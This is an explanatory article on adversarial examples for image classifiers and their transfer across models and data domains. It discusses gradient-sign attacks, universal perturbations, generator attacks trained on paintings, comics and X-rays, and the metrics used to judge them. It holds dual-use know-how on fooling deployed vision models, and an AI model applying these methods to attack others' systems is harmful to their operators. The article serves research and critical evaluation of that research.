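# Cross-domain transfer of adversarial examples

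## Adversarial examples, transfer and the meaning of "domain"

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, most often an image, that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet recognised correctly and made changes to them that are hard to see. AlexNet then labelled every altered sample they printed "ostrich". They also found that an image altered to fool one network often fooled another that they had trained separately, an effect researchers call transfer.

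In cross-domain transfer, the attacker works with a model and images of one kind, such as chest X-rays, and sends the altered images to a model that someone else built for another kind, such as everyday photographs. If such attacks work well, an operator gains little by keeping a model, its training data and even its list of classes secret. Success would also suggest that networks trained very differently share weaknesses, which is more interesting but harder to establish. These conclusions depend largely on how different the two domains were, which can be unclear because researchers use the word "domain" loosely.

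### The perturbation budget

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three values between 0 and 255. The perturbation, δ, is the difference between the altered image and the original. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any single value, so ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. With ε = 10, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 110 to 130. Budgets of 10 and 16 are common. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 throughout its benchmark of transfer attacks.

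Some papers measure size by an average instead, so their results need careful interpretation. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the root mean square of the changes over the whole image. A perturbation within a budget of 10 has a root mean square of at most 10, but the examples in the paper's main comparison averaged about 23 on this measure. Their high transfer rates therefore come from considerably larger changes to the image.

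In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why a change of 10 in 255 can overturn a decision. The model computes a weighted sum w·x of its inputs, and a perturbation δ adds w·δ to that sum. The attacker adds ε to each input whose weight is positive and subtracts ε from each input whose weight is negative, so every term increases the sum. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the sum grows by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by only ε increases the sum by 150,528 times εm.

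The attacker's advantage over random noise of the same size comes from knowing the signs of the weights. Noise pushes the sum up about as often as down, so its expected effect is zero. But if all the weights have the same size, a typical random pattern of +ε and −ε still moves the sum by roughly εm√n, which is 388εm for the same image.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method sets

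δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the cost that training minimises, θ the network's weights and y the correct label. One backward pass through the network gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the cost, and the attacker moves the value by the full ε in that direction. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this drove the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9%. The budget there was a quarter of the whole pixel range, which is tolerable only because the digits are almost pure black and white.

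### Surrogate and target

Computing a model's gradient requires access to the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has this access, including all the weights. "Black-box" covers a wider range of situations. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define it as the case in which the attacker can observe only the model's outputs. Even this access gives the attacker a lot to work with, since an attacker who can query the target can train a copy of it on its outputs, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) points out. An attacker who cannot query the target can still rely on transfer, building the adversarial example on a surrogate model and submitting it to the target without having seen any of the target's outputs.

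*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* reports that the share of adversarial examples that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the dataset. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a ten-step gradient attack with momentum, built on the convolutional network ResNet-50, succeeded on 99.9% of images against ResNet-50 itself, 57.9% against VGG-16, another convolutional network, and 14.5% against a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture. A stronger method in the same comparison reached 84.6% against VGG-16 and 46.3% against the vision transformer. Transfer between these models falls off steeply even though the domain doesn't change, since all of them classify ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes.

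Those figures are for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. Targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen wrong answer, transfer much less often. Liu and colleagues found that targeted examples made with existing methods almost never produced the chosen label on another ImageNet model. A large proportion transferred only when the team optimised each example against several surrogate models at once.

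### Single images, fixed patterns and generators

The gradient methods above require a new optimisation for every image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one fixed pattern can change a model's label for most images. The algorithm starts with a blank pattern v and goes through a set of training images. If an image plus v still gets its original label, the algorithm finds the smallest further change that moves it across the model's decision boundary, adds that change to v, and trims v back to the perturbation budget. It repeats this pass through the images until v changes the labels of enough of them.

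With ε = 10 and 10,000 training images, the pattern for VGG-F changed the predicted label of 93.7% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and the pattern for GoogLeNet changed 78.9%. The patterns also transferred between networks, though unevenly. One computed on VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on each of the five other networks, while one computed on GoogLeNet changed 39.2% of the labels on VGG-16.

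A generator, which falls between the two approaches, is a neural network that takes an image and returns an altered one of the same size. During training, the attacker passes its output to a surrogate whose weights stay fixed, and adjusts the generator so that the surrogate does worse. After training, each new image requires only one forward pass. Naseer and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, call their generator a universal function because the same network is used for every image, although the perturbation it produces differs from image to image.

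Nothing in the generator itself keeps its output near the original, so a separate step enforces the budget. Writing G(x) for the raw output, Naseer and colleagues compute

x′ = clip( min( x + ε, max( G(x), x − ε ) ) ).

Suppose a pixel has the value 120, ε is 10, and the generator returns 155. The inner step takes the larger of 155 and the lower limit, 110, which gives 155. The next step takes the smaller of 155 and the upper limit, 130, which gives 130. The outer clip keeps values between 0 and 255, so the pixel stays at 130 in the altered image.

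An output of 117 would have stayed the same, while an output of 240 would also have become 130. So when the raw output differs from the photograph by more than the budget, clipping preserves only the direction of the difference. A generator that overshoots at almost every pixel produces a perturbation made almost entirely of +10s and −10s. Such a perturbation can be much larger on average than another with the same nominal ε.

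### Three meanings of "cross-domain"

In this literature, a domain is a data distribution, such as photographs of everyday objects, comic-book pages or X-rays. The surrogate is trained on data from the source domain, and the target model on data from the target domain. Naseer and colleagues define a cross-domain black-box setting in which the attacker has no model, training data or label list from the target domain. Researchers also use "cross-domain" for experiments that meet only part of this definition.

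In the loosest use of "cross-domain", only the generator's training images come from another domain. For example, an attacker trains a generator on paintings, using a surrogate trained on ImageNet, and then attacks another ImageNet classifier. The attacker needs no photographs, but relies on a surrogate that was trained on over a million of them. A stricter experiment also takes the surrogate from a different domain than the target. The 2019 attack did this with a network for diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays, and Zhang and colleagues (2022) used ImageNet models to attack classifiers for other kinds of images. The term can also refer to computing one perturbation and adding it to images from several datasets. This tests whether the pattern depends on the images, and does not require a surrogate from another domain.

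| What is foreign | Images used to build the attack | Model used to build the attack | What the attacker lacks | Image to be altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generator's training images | Source domain, e.g. paintings | A surrogate trained on the target model's kind of data | The target model | In hand |
| The surrogate's training data | Source domain, e.g. X-rays | A surrogate trained on the source domain, with its own classes | The target model, its training data and its label list | In hand |
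| The images that receive one fixed perturbation | One dataset, or a few | Any, sometimes the target model itself | The other datasets, while computing the pattern | In hand |

Only the middle row matches the cross-domain black-box setting. A 99% success rate from the top row and a 40% success rate from the middle row measure different things, and the top-row figure can easily appear in the abstract of a paper whose title implies the middle-row setting.

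An attacker always has the image to be altered, so even in the strictest setting some information from the target domain enters the attack when the perturbation is made. A generator takes the image as input and fits its pattern to the edges and textures there, whatever data it was trained on. An image-specific method goes further and optimises the perturbation on that image. But the attacker has no useful prediction for the image, because a surrogate trained to detect pneumonia can only return a pneumonia score when given a photograph of a dog. The attack therefore has to disturb the surrogate's response to the image and rely on this also disturbing the target model's response.

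### Fooling rate, accuracy after attack and the noise baseline

Most results are reported as either a fooling rate or accuracy after attack. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes after the perturbation. Accuracy after attack is the share of perturbed images that the target model still classifies correctly, so a lower value means a stronger attack. The two figures do not necessarily add up to 100%.

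Suppose a target model classifies 80 of 100 clean images correctly, and an attacker perturbs all 100. Of the 80 correctly classified images, 30 become wrong. Of the other 20, 12 move to a different wrong label, 2 move to the right one, and 6 keep their old label. The fooling rate, which counts every changed label, is 30 + 12 + 2 = 44%. Accuracy after the attack is 50 + 2 = 52%. The error rate is therefore 48%, but it was already 20% on clean images, so accuracy fell by 28 points. Fourteen of the 44 "fooled" images were misclassified before the attack, so changing their labels did not reduce accuracy, and two of those changes increased it. The worse the target model is on clean images, the more such changes can inflate the fooling rate.

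Definitions differ between papers as well. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count changed labels, as in the 2019 attack. Wang and colleagues count answers that differ from the true label, which gives 48% in the example. Liu and colleagues tested only images that every model already classified correctly, which would give 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives two meanings for "fooling rate": the share of images that the target model misclassifies, and, among the examples that fool the surrogate, the share that also fool the target. If 60 of 100 images fool the surrogate and the target misclassifies 45 of those 60, the rate under the second meaning is 75%. The second meaning makes little sense across domains, where the surrogate has no correct label for the image.

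Whichever figure a paper uses, it needs a noise baseline, the effect of random noise with the same budget. Noise also flips labels, especially when the model gave two classes similar scores. Naseer and colleagues measured this on ImageNet. At ε = 10, Gaussian noise changed 23.59% of VGG-19's predicted labels and 17.05% of those of DenseNet-121, another convolutional network. At ε = 32, it changed 61.07% and 39.90%, so an attack with a 60% fooling rate against VGG-19 at that budget would be no better than random noise. Accuracy needs the same baseline, since VGG-19 under noise alone classified 64.65% of the images correctly at ε = 10 and 35.48% at ε = 32. Readers also need the clean accuracy to separate the errors caused by noise from those the model makes without it.

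In the early MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial examples built on a small two-layer network did not raise the error rate of a heavily regularised linear classifier. Its error on these examples was 21.1%, which could be mistaken for modest transfer without the baseline of 21.2% on the same images unperturbed.

Random noise is still a weak baseline. By the argument about weighted sums, a random pattern is close to the least harmful perturbation of a given size, so beating it shows that the adversarial perturbation has some structure to which the target responds, but not where that structure came from. The comparison can also be unfair if the attack changes every pixel by the full ε and the noise does not. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) used a tighter control, shuffling the rows and columns of the adversarial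 perturbation, which keeps every value and changes only the arrangement. The shuffled versions had almost no effect. One detector's score fell from 58.70 to 58.33 with the shuffled perturbation, compared with 3.61 with the original.

### Transfer between training sets before 2019

Researchers were separating the surrogate's training data from the target's well before anyone spoke of cross-domain attacks. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two disjoint halves and trained networks on each. Adversarial examples built on a network from one half raised the error of an identically designed network from the other half to 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for noise of about the same size. With perturbations about two thirds larger, the error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The examples transferred better to a network that had different layer widths but was trained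 on the same half as the surrogate, raising its error to 26.2% with the smaller perturbations and 98% with the larger ones, so shared images mattered more here than shared design.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the study of transfer to different kinds of model. They measured transfer between all pairs of a set of machine-learning techniques and attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. According to Liu and colleagues, the attacker queried the service for labels and trained a substitute model on them, so the substitute learned the same task as the target.

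Xie and colleagues came closest to a systematic comparison. They attacked object detectors, which draw boxes around things, and segmentation networks, which label every pixel. They scored detectors by mean average precision, where 100 is perfect. Two detectors of the same design were trained on non-overlapping photographs from the 2007 and 2012 editions of the Pascal VOC dataset. Perturbations made on each detector also worked on the other, lowering one score from 56.03 to 25.40 and the other from 58.70 to 30.41. Changing the architecture reduced transfer far more than changing the data. Perturbations made on the 2007 detector, which used a network called ZFNet, lowered the score of a VGG-based detector trained on the same images only from 69.14 to 66.01. Transfer was stronger than this between different tasks when the architecture stayed the same. Perturbations made on a VGG segmentation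 network lowered a VGG detector's score from 68.88 to 56.33.

This reverses the order that Szegedy and colleagues found on MNIST, perhaps because their two networks differed only in layer width. The training data still had some effect in the detection experiments. When the surrogate's training set included the 2007 images as well as the 2012 ones, the 2007 detector's score fell to 13.14 instead of 30.41. That surrogate also had more training data overall, but part of the difference may well come from the shared photographs.

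Researchers disagreed about why adversarial examples transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation aligned with one model's weights is also aligned with the other's. Liu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet models and found that their gradient directions were orthogonal, although their decision boundaries lined up well. If two classifiers of the same photographs do not share gradient directions, similar weights alone are unlikely to explain transfer from X-rays to photographs.

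None of these experiments clearly tested transfer between very different kinds of data. Both halves of MNIST contain the same ten digits in roughly the same proportions, and both editions of Pascal VOC contain the same twenty kinds of object. The closest was an attack by Liu and colleagues on Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service. They knew neither its model nor its training data, and its labels were quite different from ImageNet's, but both untargeted and targeted examples built on ImageNet models fooled it. Liu and colleagues nominally had as little information as the attacker in the 2019 setting. But an experimenter can measure transfer between different domains only if the data are known to differ, and Clarifai's training images may well have been much like ImageNet's, since the service labels everyday pictures.

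## Generators trained on paintings, comics and chest X-rays

In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer and colleagues avoided the uncertainty of the Clarifai test by choosing both the source and the target data. They trained generators on paintings, comic-book pages and chest X-rays, used them to alter ImageNet photographs, and tested the altered photographs on ImageNet classifiers. In most of the experiments the surrogate was also an ImageNet classifier, and fooling rates reached 99% at ε = 10. In one experiment the surrogate was ChexNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, and fooling rates at the same budget ranged from 20.53% to 48.47%. Only the ChexNet experiment meets the paper's definition of the cross-domain black-box setting.

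### A generator trained against a frozen classifier

Naseer and colleagues describe the attack in terms of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces fake images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The attack only loosely resembles a GAN, because its discriminator is the frozen surrogate, which does not classify images as real or fake. The generator, whose design comes from earlier work on artistic style transfer, shrinks the image, passes it through a stack of residual blocks and enlarges the result to the original size.

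Training repeats five steps:

1. Take a batch of images x from the source domain.
2. Pass them through the generator, whose raw output may differ from the original by any amount.
3. Clip each output to within ε of its original, which gives the altered image x′.
4. Run both x and x′ through the surrogate to get two lists of class scores, a for the clean image and a′ for the altered one.
5. Compute the loss from these scores, pass its gradient back to the generator, and change the generator's weights so that the loss increases.

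The training images need no labels. A painting has no correct ImageNet class, so the generator learns to move the surrogate's prediction away from y, the surrogate's top class for the clean image. When the surrogate is ChexNet and the images are comics, y is a chest diagnosis that has no meaning for the image, and the generator learns to change it.

Clipping also blocks some gradients during training. If a pixel's raw output is more than ε from the original, a small change to it doesn't change x′, so that pixel passes no gradient back. Its raw value still changes, because the generator applies the same weights across the whole image and gradients from other pixels keep updating them.

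The team used about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comic-book images and 10,000 chest X-rays, with ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs for comparison. For attacks on ordinary classifiers, they trained the generators for ten passes through the paintings, comics or X-rays, and expected that more passes would improve the results.

### The relativistic loss

The usual way to train such a generator is to maximise the surrogate's cross-entropy on the altered image:

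CE = −log p′_y, where p′ = softmax(a′), so that p′ᵢ = exp(a′ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(a′ₖ).

The clean scores do not appear in this formula. Naseer and colleagues argued that ignoring them does nothing to encourage transfer, and adapted a "relativistic" loss from GAN research that compares the two lists of scores:

RCE = −log r_y, where r = softmax(a′ − a).

This loss grows when class y's score falls from its clean value while other classes' scores rise from theirs. The paper first defines the surrogate's outputs as class probabilities, but its derivation uses raw scores, which leave the loss without an upper limit. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so with 1,000 classes a loss built on their differences could rise by only about 1 from its starting value.

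To get the gradients, write out the logarithms:

CE = −a′_y + log Σₖ exp(a′ₖ)

RCE = −(a′_y − a_y) + log Σₖ exp(a′ₖ − aₖ)

The clean scores do not depend on the generator, so they count as constants. Differentiating with respect to the altered score a′ᵢ gives

∂CE/∂a′ᵢ = p′ᵢ − [i = y]

∂RCE/∂a′ᵢ = rᵢ − [i = y],

where the bracket is 1 for class y and 0 for every other class.

Suppose the surrogate has three classes, the clean scores are (8, 2, 0), and y is the first class. Before any perturbation, the softmax gives class y a probability of 0.997, so the cross-entropy gradient for that class is only −0.003. For the relativistic loss, all the differences a′ − a are zero, so r gives every class a probability of one third and the gradient is −0.67. In a model with 1,000 classes, it would be −0.999. The table follows the same image as the attack proceeds, with illustrative scores.

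| State of the attack | Altered scores a′ | Cross-entropy gradient | Relativistic gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation yet | (8, 2, 0) | (−0.003, 0.002, 0.000) | (−0.667, 0.333, 0.333) |
| Scores closer together | (4, 3, 1) | (−0.295, 0.259, 0.035) | (−0.997, 0.498, 0.498) |
| Label changed | (2, 5, 4) | (−0.965, 0.705, 0.259) | (−1.000, 0.269, 0.731) |

The relativistic gradient for class y starts out more than 200 times as large as the cross-entropy gradient, but the two are nearly equal by the time the label has changed. At the start, almost all the upward push from cross-entropy is on the runner-up, while the relativistic loss spreads it evenly over the other classes. In the last row, the strongest upward push from cross-entropy is on the class now in the lead, while that from the relativistic loss is on the class that has risen most, which is the third.

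### Are the gradients always larger?

One reviewer of *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* for the NeurIPS conference complained that the draft gave no fundamental reason why the loss helps. The published version offers a sketch proof that the relativistic loss always sends back larger gradients than cross-entropy. It compares

p′_y = exp(a′_y) / (exp(a′_y) + Σₖ exp(a′ₖ))

r_y = exp(a′_y − a_y) / (exp(a′_y − a_y) + Σₖ exp(a′ₖ − aₖ)),

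where the sums now run over the classes other than y. According to the sketch, subtracting the clean scores makes the term for class y smaller and the sum over the other classes larger. That would make r_y smaller than p′_y, and the gradient for class y, whose size is 1 − r_y, larger than 1 − p′_y.

The step about the other classes is wrong in general because their sum grows only if enough of their clean scores are negative. In the example before any perturbation, their sum falls from e² + e⁰ ≈ 8.4 to 1 + 1 = 2. The conclusion still holds there because the term for class y falls much further, from e⁸ ≈ 2,981 to 1.

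The proof can be repaired by dividing through by the term for class y:

1/p′_y = 1 + Σₖ exp(a′ₖ − a′_y)

1/r_y = 1 + Σₖ exp(a′ₖ − a′_y) · exp(a_y − aₖ)

Multiplying each term of the upper sum by exp(a_y − aₖ) gives the matching term of the lower sum. If class y has the highest clean score, every multiplier is greater than 1, so r_y is smaller than p′_y for any perturbation.

The paper makes the same claim for images that the classifier gets wrong before the attack, but the claim doesn't hold for them. If the correct class in the example is the second one, with a clean score of 2, its gradient before any perturbation is −0.998 with cross-entropy and only −0.667 with the relativistic loss. With 1,000 classes, the relativistic gradient at this point is smaller in magnitude by at most 0.001. The problem also can't arise when the generator is trained against the surrogate's own top class, as it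 must be with unlabelled paintings.

These results apply to gradients at the class scores. The gradient at the generator's weights is probably larger too, but contributions from different classes can cancel during backpropagation.

It is also unclear why larger gradients would help. Adam, the optimiser used to train the generators, divides each update by a running average of the gradient's recent size, so multiplying every gradient by ten would leave training almost unchanged. The paper's evidence of larger gradients comes from a ten-step momentum attack on 100 images, and each step uses only the sign of the gradient.

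The balance between images in a batch seems a more likely reason. Under cross-entropy, an image in the state of the table's last row has a class-y gradient about 340 times that of an image the attack has not yet affected. Under the relativistic loss, the ratio is 1.5. Most of each cross-entropy update may therefore go to images that already fool the surrogate, leaving little for those that don't. The difference in ratios follows from the formulas, but the experiments do not isolate its effect.

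Other losses may have the same advantage. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that an attack using a loss on the raw scores can push a class score past a limit that an attack using cross-entropy cannot exceed. Comparing a relativistic loss only with cross-entropy therefore can't show whether a relativistic loss is necessary.

Naseer and colleagues attribute the transfer to a "contrastive" signal that does not depend on the data distribution. Four years later, Gu and colleagues still said only that the loss "is believed to provide" such a signal.

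### Foreign images, ImageNet surrogate

The table gives fooling rates on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at ε = 10. The universal pattern column shows results for the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The other columns show results for generators, labeled by their training images.

| Surrogate | Target model | Universal pattern | Paintings | Comics | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
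| VGG-16 | VGG-16 | 78.30% | 99.58% | 99.83% | 99.75% |
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 73.10% | 98.97% | 99.56% | 99.44% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | 63.40% | 47.90% | 58.18% | 52.64% |
| VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | 58.00% | 40.98% | 42.61% | 53.02% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 47.00% | 86.95% | 88.94% | 95.40% |
| ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 | 84.00% | 98.03% | 94.18% | 99.02% |

The 99% figures come from white-box attacks or from transfer between VGG-16 and VGG-19, two versions of the same design. When attacks transfer from either VGG model to ResNet-152, the rates drop to between 41% and 58%, and the older universal pattern does better than all three generators. The abstract's claim of a new state of the art in the black-box setting therefore doesn't hold for every pair of models.

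The generator's training images matter much less than the choice of models. Comics gave a higher rate than ImageNet photographs in half of these rows. The largest difference was about 12 points, between paintings and photographs with VGG-19 as the surrogate and ResNet-152 as the target.

Naseer and colleagues also compared their generators with attacks that optimise a perturbation for each image, using 1,000 photographs, ε = 16 and the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Their paintings generator fooled Inception-v4 on 99.7% of images, Inception-ResNet-v2 on 99.8% and a 152-layer ResNet on 98.9%. The strongest per-image method with this surrogate, which transforms both the input and the gradient, reached 75.2%, 69.2% and 59.2%. The paper reports an average absolute gain of 46.6%, but that is the relative gain; the absolute gain calculated from its table is 31.6 percentage points.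 The result is still impressive because the generator needs only one forward pass per image. It fooled adversarially trained models less often.

### What the loss adds

The cleanest test of the relativistic loss uses a generator trained on paintings with a ResNet-152 surrogate. Replacing ordinary cross-entropy with this loss raised the share of images on which the generator fooled VGG-16 from 79.21% to 86.95%. The rate rose from 78.96% to 85.88% for VGG-19, from 69.32% to 77.81% for the small network SqueezeNet, and from 66.45% to 75.21% for DenseNet-121.

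The relativistic loss adds a useful 7 to 9 points on every model, but most of the transfer from paintings to photographs occurs without it, even though Naseer and colleagues present it as the feature that "explicitly enforces" domain-invariant patterns. The universal pattern computed on ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on 47.00% of images. Switching to a generator with the ordinary loss accounts for about 32 of the 40 points between that pattern and the relativistic generator, and the relativistic loss accounts for the other 8. The test used an ImageNet surrogate, so it doesn't test whether the loss helps when the surrogate comes from another domain.

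The comparison between clean and altered scores also drops out when the attack is targeted. The paper's objective is then to minimise

CE(a′, y′) + CE(a, y),

where y′ is the chosen wrong label. The second term depends only on the clean image and the frozen surrogate, so nothing the generator does can change it. The generator is left with an ordinary cross-entropy loss towards y′.

*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) used a better loss, which trains the generator to make the surrogate's outputs on perturbed images match the distribution of its outputs on images of the target class. At ε = 16, this loss alone gave more than twice the 2019 attack's transfer rate from ResNet-50 to a VGG-16 trained on stylised ImageNet images.

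### Why paintings are enough

Paintings may work well because the generator doesn't need to learn much from them. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, 2020) fed a photograph, a perturbation and their sum separately to an ImageNet-trained VGG-19. They measured how closely the class scores for the sum correlated with the scores for each part.

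They first tried this with 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 pairs, the sum received the label of one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases that was the more strongly correlated photograph. In the other 555 pairs, the sum received a label that neither photograph had.

They then added a universal perturbation designed to produce the label "sea lion". The scores for the altered photograph correlated strongly with those for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those for the clean photograph. An untargeted universal perturbation also influenced the scores more than the photograph did, though less clearly. Perturbations optimised for a single image showed the opposite pattern, and the network responded to them alone as it would to noise. The main analysis uses one randomly chosen photograph, so the exact correlations are weak evidence.

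Zhang and colleagues concluded that a universal perturbation contains strong features, while the photographs it is added to act like noise. If so, an attacker can optimise the perturbation on any varied set of images. They tested this by computing targeted universal perturbations on unrelated images, and did about as well as methods that used the original training data. *Dominant Patterns* (2021) reports a similar result for untargeted patterns computed on MS COCO photographs and on images generated by BigGAN.

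The 2019 generator adds a pattern that varies from image to image, so a reviewer of *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* objected to the term "instance-agnostic". But another reviewer noticed that every altered photograph shown with its new label was classified as "Jigsaw Puzzle", and asked whether paintings are biased towards that class. The published figure shows five such photographs, including a bee-eater and an impala, altered by a generator trained on paintings to fool Inception-v3.

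Five images are weak evidence, but they fit Zhang and colleagues' account. The generator may have learned to draw the features of one ImageNet class over whatever image it receives. The surrogate learned those features from ImageNet, and so did every target model in these experiments. The effective part of the attack would then come from ImageNet, even though the generator was trained on paintings. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that training data and labels shared with the target inflate reported transfer.

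### The chest X-ray surrogate

Naseer and colleagues trained generators on paintings, comics and X-rays with ChexNet as the surrogate, so the attacker no longer had a model trained to recognise ImageNet's classes. They tested the generators on three ImageNet classifiers, and the table shows fooling rates on the 50,000 validation images.

| ε | Target model | Gaussian noise | Paintings | Comics | X-rays |
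|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | VGG-19 | 23.59% | 47.12% | 48.47% | 40.81% |
| 10 | ResNet-50 | 18.06% | 31.52% | 33.69% | 22.00% |
| 10 | DenseNet-121 | 17.05% | 29.00% | 31.81% | 20.53% |
| 16 | VGG-19 | 33.80% | 66.52% | 67.75% | 62.14% |
| 16 | ResNet-50 | 25.76% | 47.51% | 51.78% | 34.49% |
| 16 | DenseNet-121 | 23.30% | 44.50% | 50.37% | 31.81% |
| 32 | VGG-19 | 61.07% | 87.08% | 87.90% | 88.12% |
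| 32 | ResNet-50 | 47.21% | 69.05% | 71.91% | 62.17% |
| 32 | DenseNet-121 | 39.90% | 63.78% | 71.85% | 59.49% |

Every generator beat the noise baseline, but by very different margins. At ε = 10, the comics generator changed VGG-19's label about twice as often as noise did. The X-ray generator, the only one built entirely from medical data, changed ResNet-50's label just 4 percentage points more often than noise did. ResNet-50 classified 67.72% of the X-ray generator's images correctly, compared with 70.74% under noise. Naseer and colleagues describe transfer from ChexNet as "much better than the Gaussian noise", which is fair for VGG-19 but not for ResNet-50.

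With 50,000 test images, sampling error is about 0.2 points, so the choice of photographs doesn't explain the 4-point gap. The gap might come from a difference in perturbation size, if the generator used the full budget at nearly every pixel and the noise did not. If the noise had a standard deviation of 10 before clipping to ±10, its root mean square would be about 7.2, and a perturbation of ±10 at every pixel would be 39% larger.

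At the two smaller budgets, noise changed 18.06% of ResNet-50's labels (ε = 10) and 25.76% (ε = 16). By linear interpolation, noise about 31% larger than that at ε = 10 would have matched the X-ray generator's 22.00%. For DenseNet-121, the noise would have to be 33% larger. Size alone could therefore explain both results, although this depends on how the team generated the noise. Size is much less likely to explain the X-ray result on VGG-19 or any of the results for paintings and comics, where the noise would have to be at least twice as large.

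The paper's conclusion gives success rates of about 88% and 72% for generators trained on X-rays and comics, without stating the perturbation budget. Only the rows for ε = 32 contain figures close to these. The 88% matches the X-ray and comics results on VGG-19, which appears as VGG-16 in the conclusion, and the 72% matches the comics results on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. At ε = 32, an attacker can shift each pixel value by an eighth of its range, and noise alone changes between 40% and 61% of the labels.

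The abstract's 99% is for ε = 10. The sentence that gives this figure lists medical images alongside paintings and cartoons, but the highest rate for X-rays in the ChexNet experiment at the same ε is 40.81%.

The training images made more difference here than they usually did with ImageNet surrogates. Against ResNet-50 at ε = 10, replacing X-rays with comics raised the margin over noise from 4 points to 16. Naseer and colleagues point out that X-rays have little texture, which ImageNet models rely on heavily. The X-ray set was also the smallest, with a fifth as many images as the comics set. Comics and paintings are colour pictures that often show people, animals and objects, so they give the attacker training data that is more like ImageNet, even though none of it comes from there.

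Sharing an architecture gave no consistent advantage. ChexNet is a DenseNet-121, yet at ε = 10 the ImageNet DenseNet-121 had the lowest fooling rates of the three targets and the smallest margins over noise. At ε = 32, however, the comics generator had its largest margin over noise, 32 points, against this model.

These figures are harder to check than those for ImageNet surrogates. Naseer's *Pytorch Implementation of "Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations"* includes trained generators for VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152, but lists none for ChexNet.

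### Are the adversaries "domain-invariant"?

With comics as the training images, ε = 10 and VGG-19 as the target, the fooling rate was 88.84% with ResNet-152 as the surrogate (65 points above noise) and 48.47% with ChexNet (25 points above noise). Naseer and colleagues say that they demonstrated "domain-invariant adversaries" and a common adversarial space across datasets and models, but if the perturbations were strictly domain-invariant, the surrogate's training data would matter little.

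Part of this drop may come from architecture, since ResNet-152 and ChexNet differ in design as well as in training data. The generator trained on comics reached only 58.18% between VGG-16 and ResNet-152, which were both trained on ImageNet. Using an ImageNet-trained DenseNet-121 as the surrogate would have separated the effects of architecture and training data, because it has the same design as ChexNet. How much ChexNet differs from the ImageNet models also depends on the weights its training started from.

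The figures support a weaker claim, that perturbations built on a chest X-ray model can disturb ImageNet classifiers more than noise does. When the generator is trained on comics and ε = 16, they change about twice as many labels as noise on all three targets. Every target model classifies ImageNet photographs, so the figures don't show whether a generator trained against an ImageNet model would do better or worse against a chest X-ray classifier.

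A test in the paper's supplement removes the overlap in classes that surrogate and target models usually have. The team divided ImageNet into two disjoint sets of 500 classes and trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 from scratch on each set. They then used 25,000 validation images to measure how well adversarial examples transferred to classes the surrogate had never seen. Examples made with the relativistic loss lowered accuracy more than those made with cross-entropy in every case.

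Training from scratch rules out shared pretraining, and the split rules out shared classes and training photographs. But both halves consist of everyday photographs from the same collection, so the result is evidence for transfer to new classes within one kind of image. The two halves differ much less from each other than X-rays differ from photographs.

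## Attacking unknown classifiers from ImageNet alone

In the ChexNet experiment, the attacker had a narrow medical model and a small set of images. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, reversed the direction. Their attacker has ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs and the many classifiers trained on them, and attacks models that classify birds, aircraft or house numbers. This is the cross-domain black-box setting, and the attacker can't query the target either. (Qilong Zhang, who led this work, is not the Zhang of the 2020 study of universal perturbations.)

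At ε = 10, the BIA attack lowered the average accuracy of nine classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft from 90.85% to 29.23%, and to 20.75% with an added module. The largest drop for a house-number classifier was from 96.03% to 81.54%. The paper concludes that keeping a deployed model secret does not make it safe. The bird, car and aircraft results support this much better than the house-number result does.

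### Features instead of class scores

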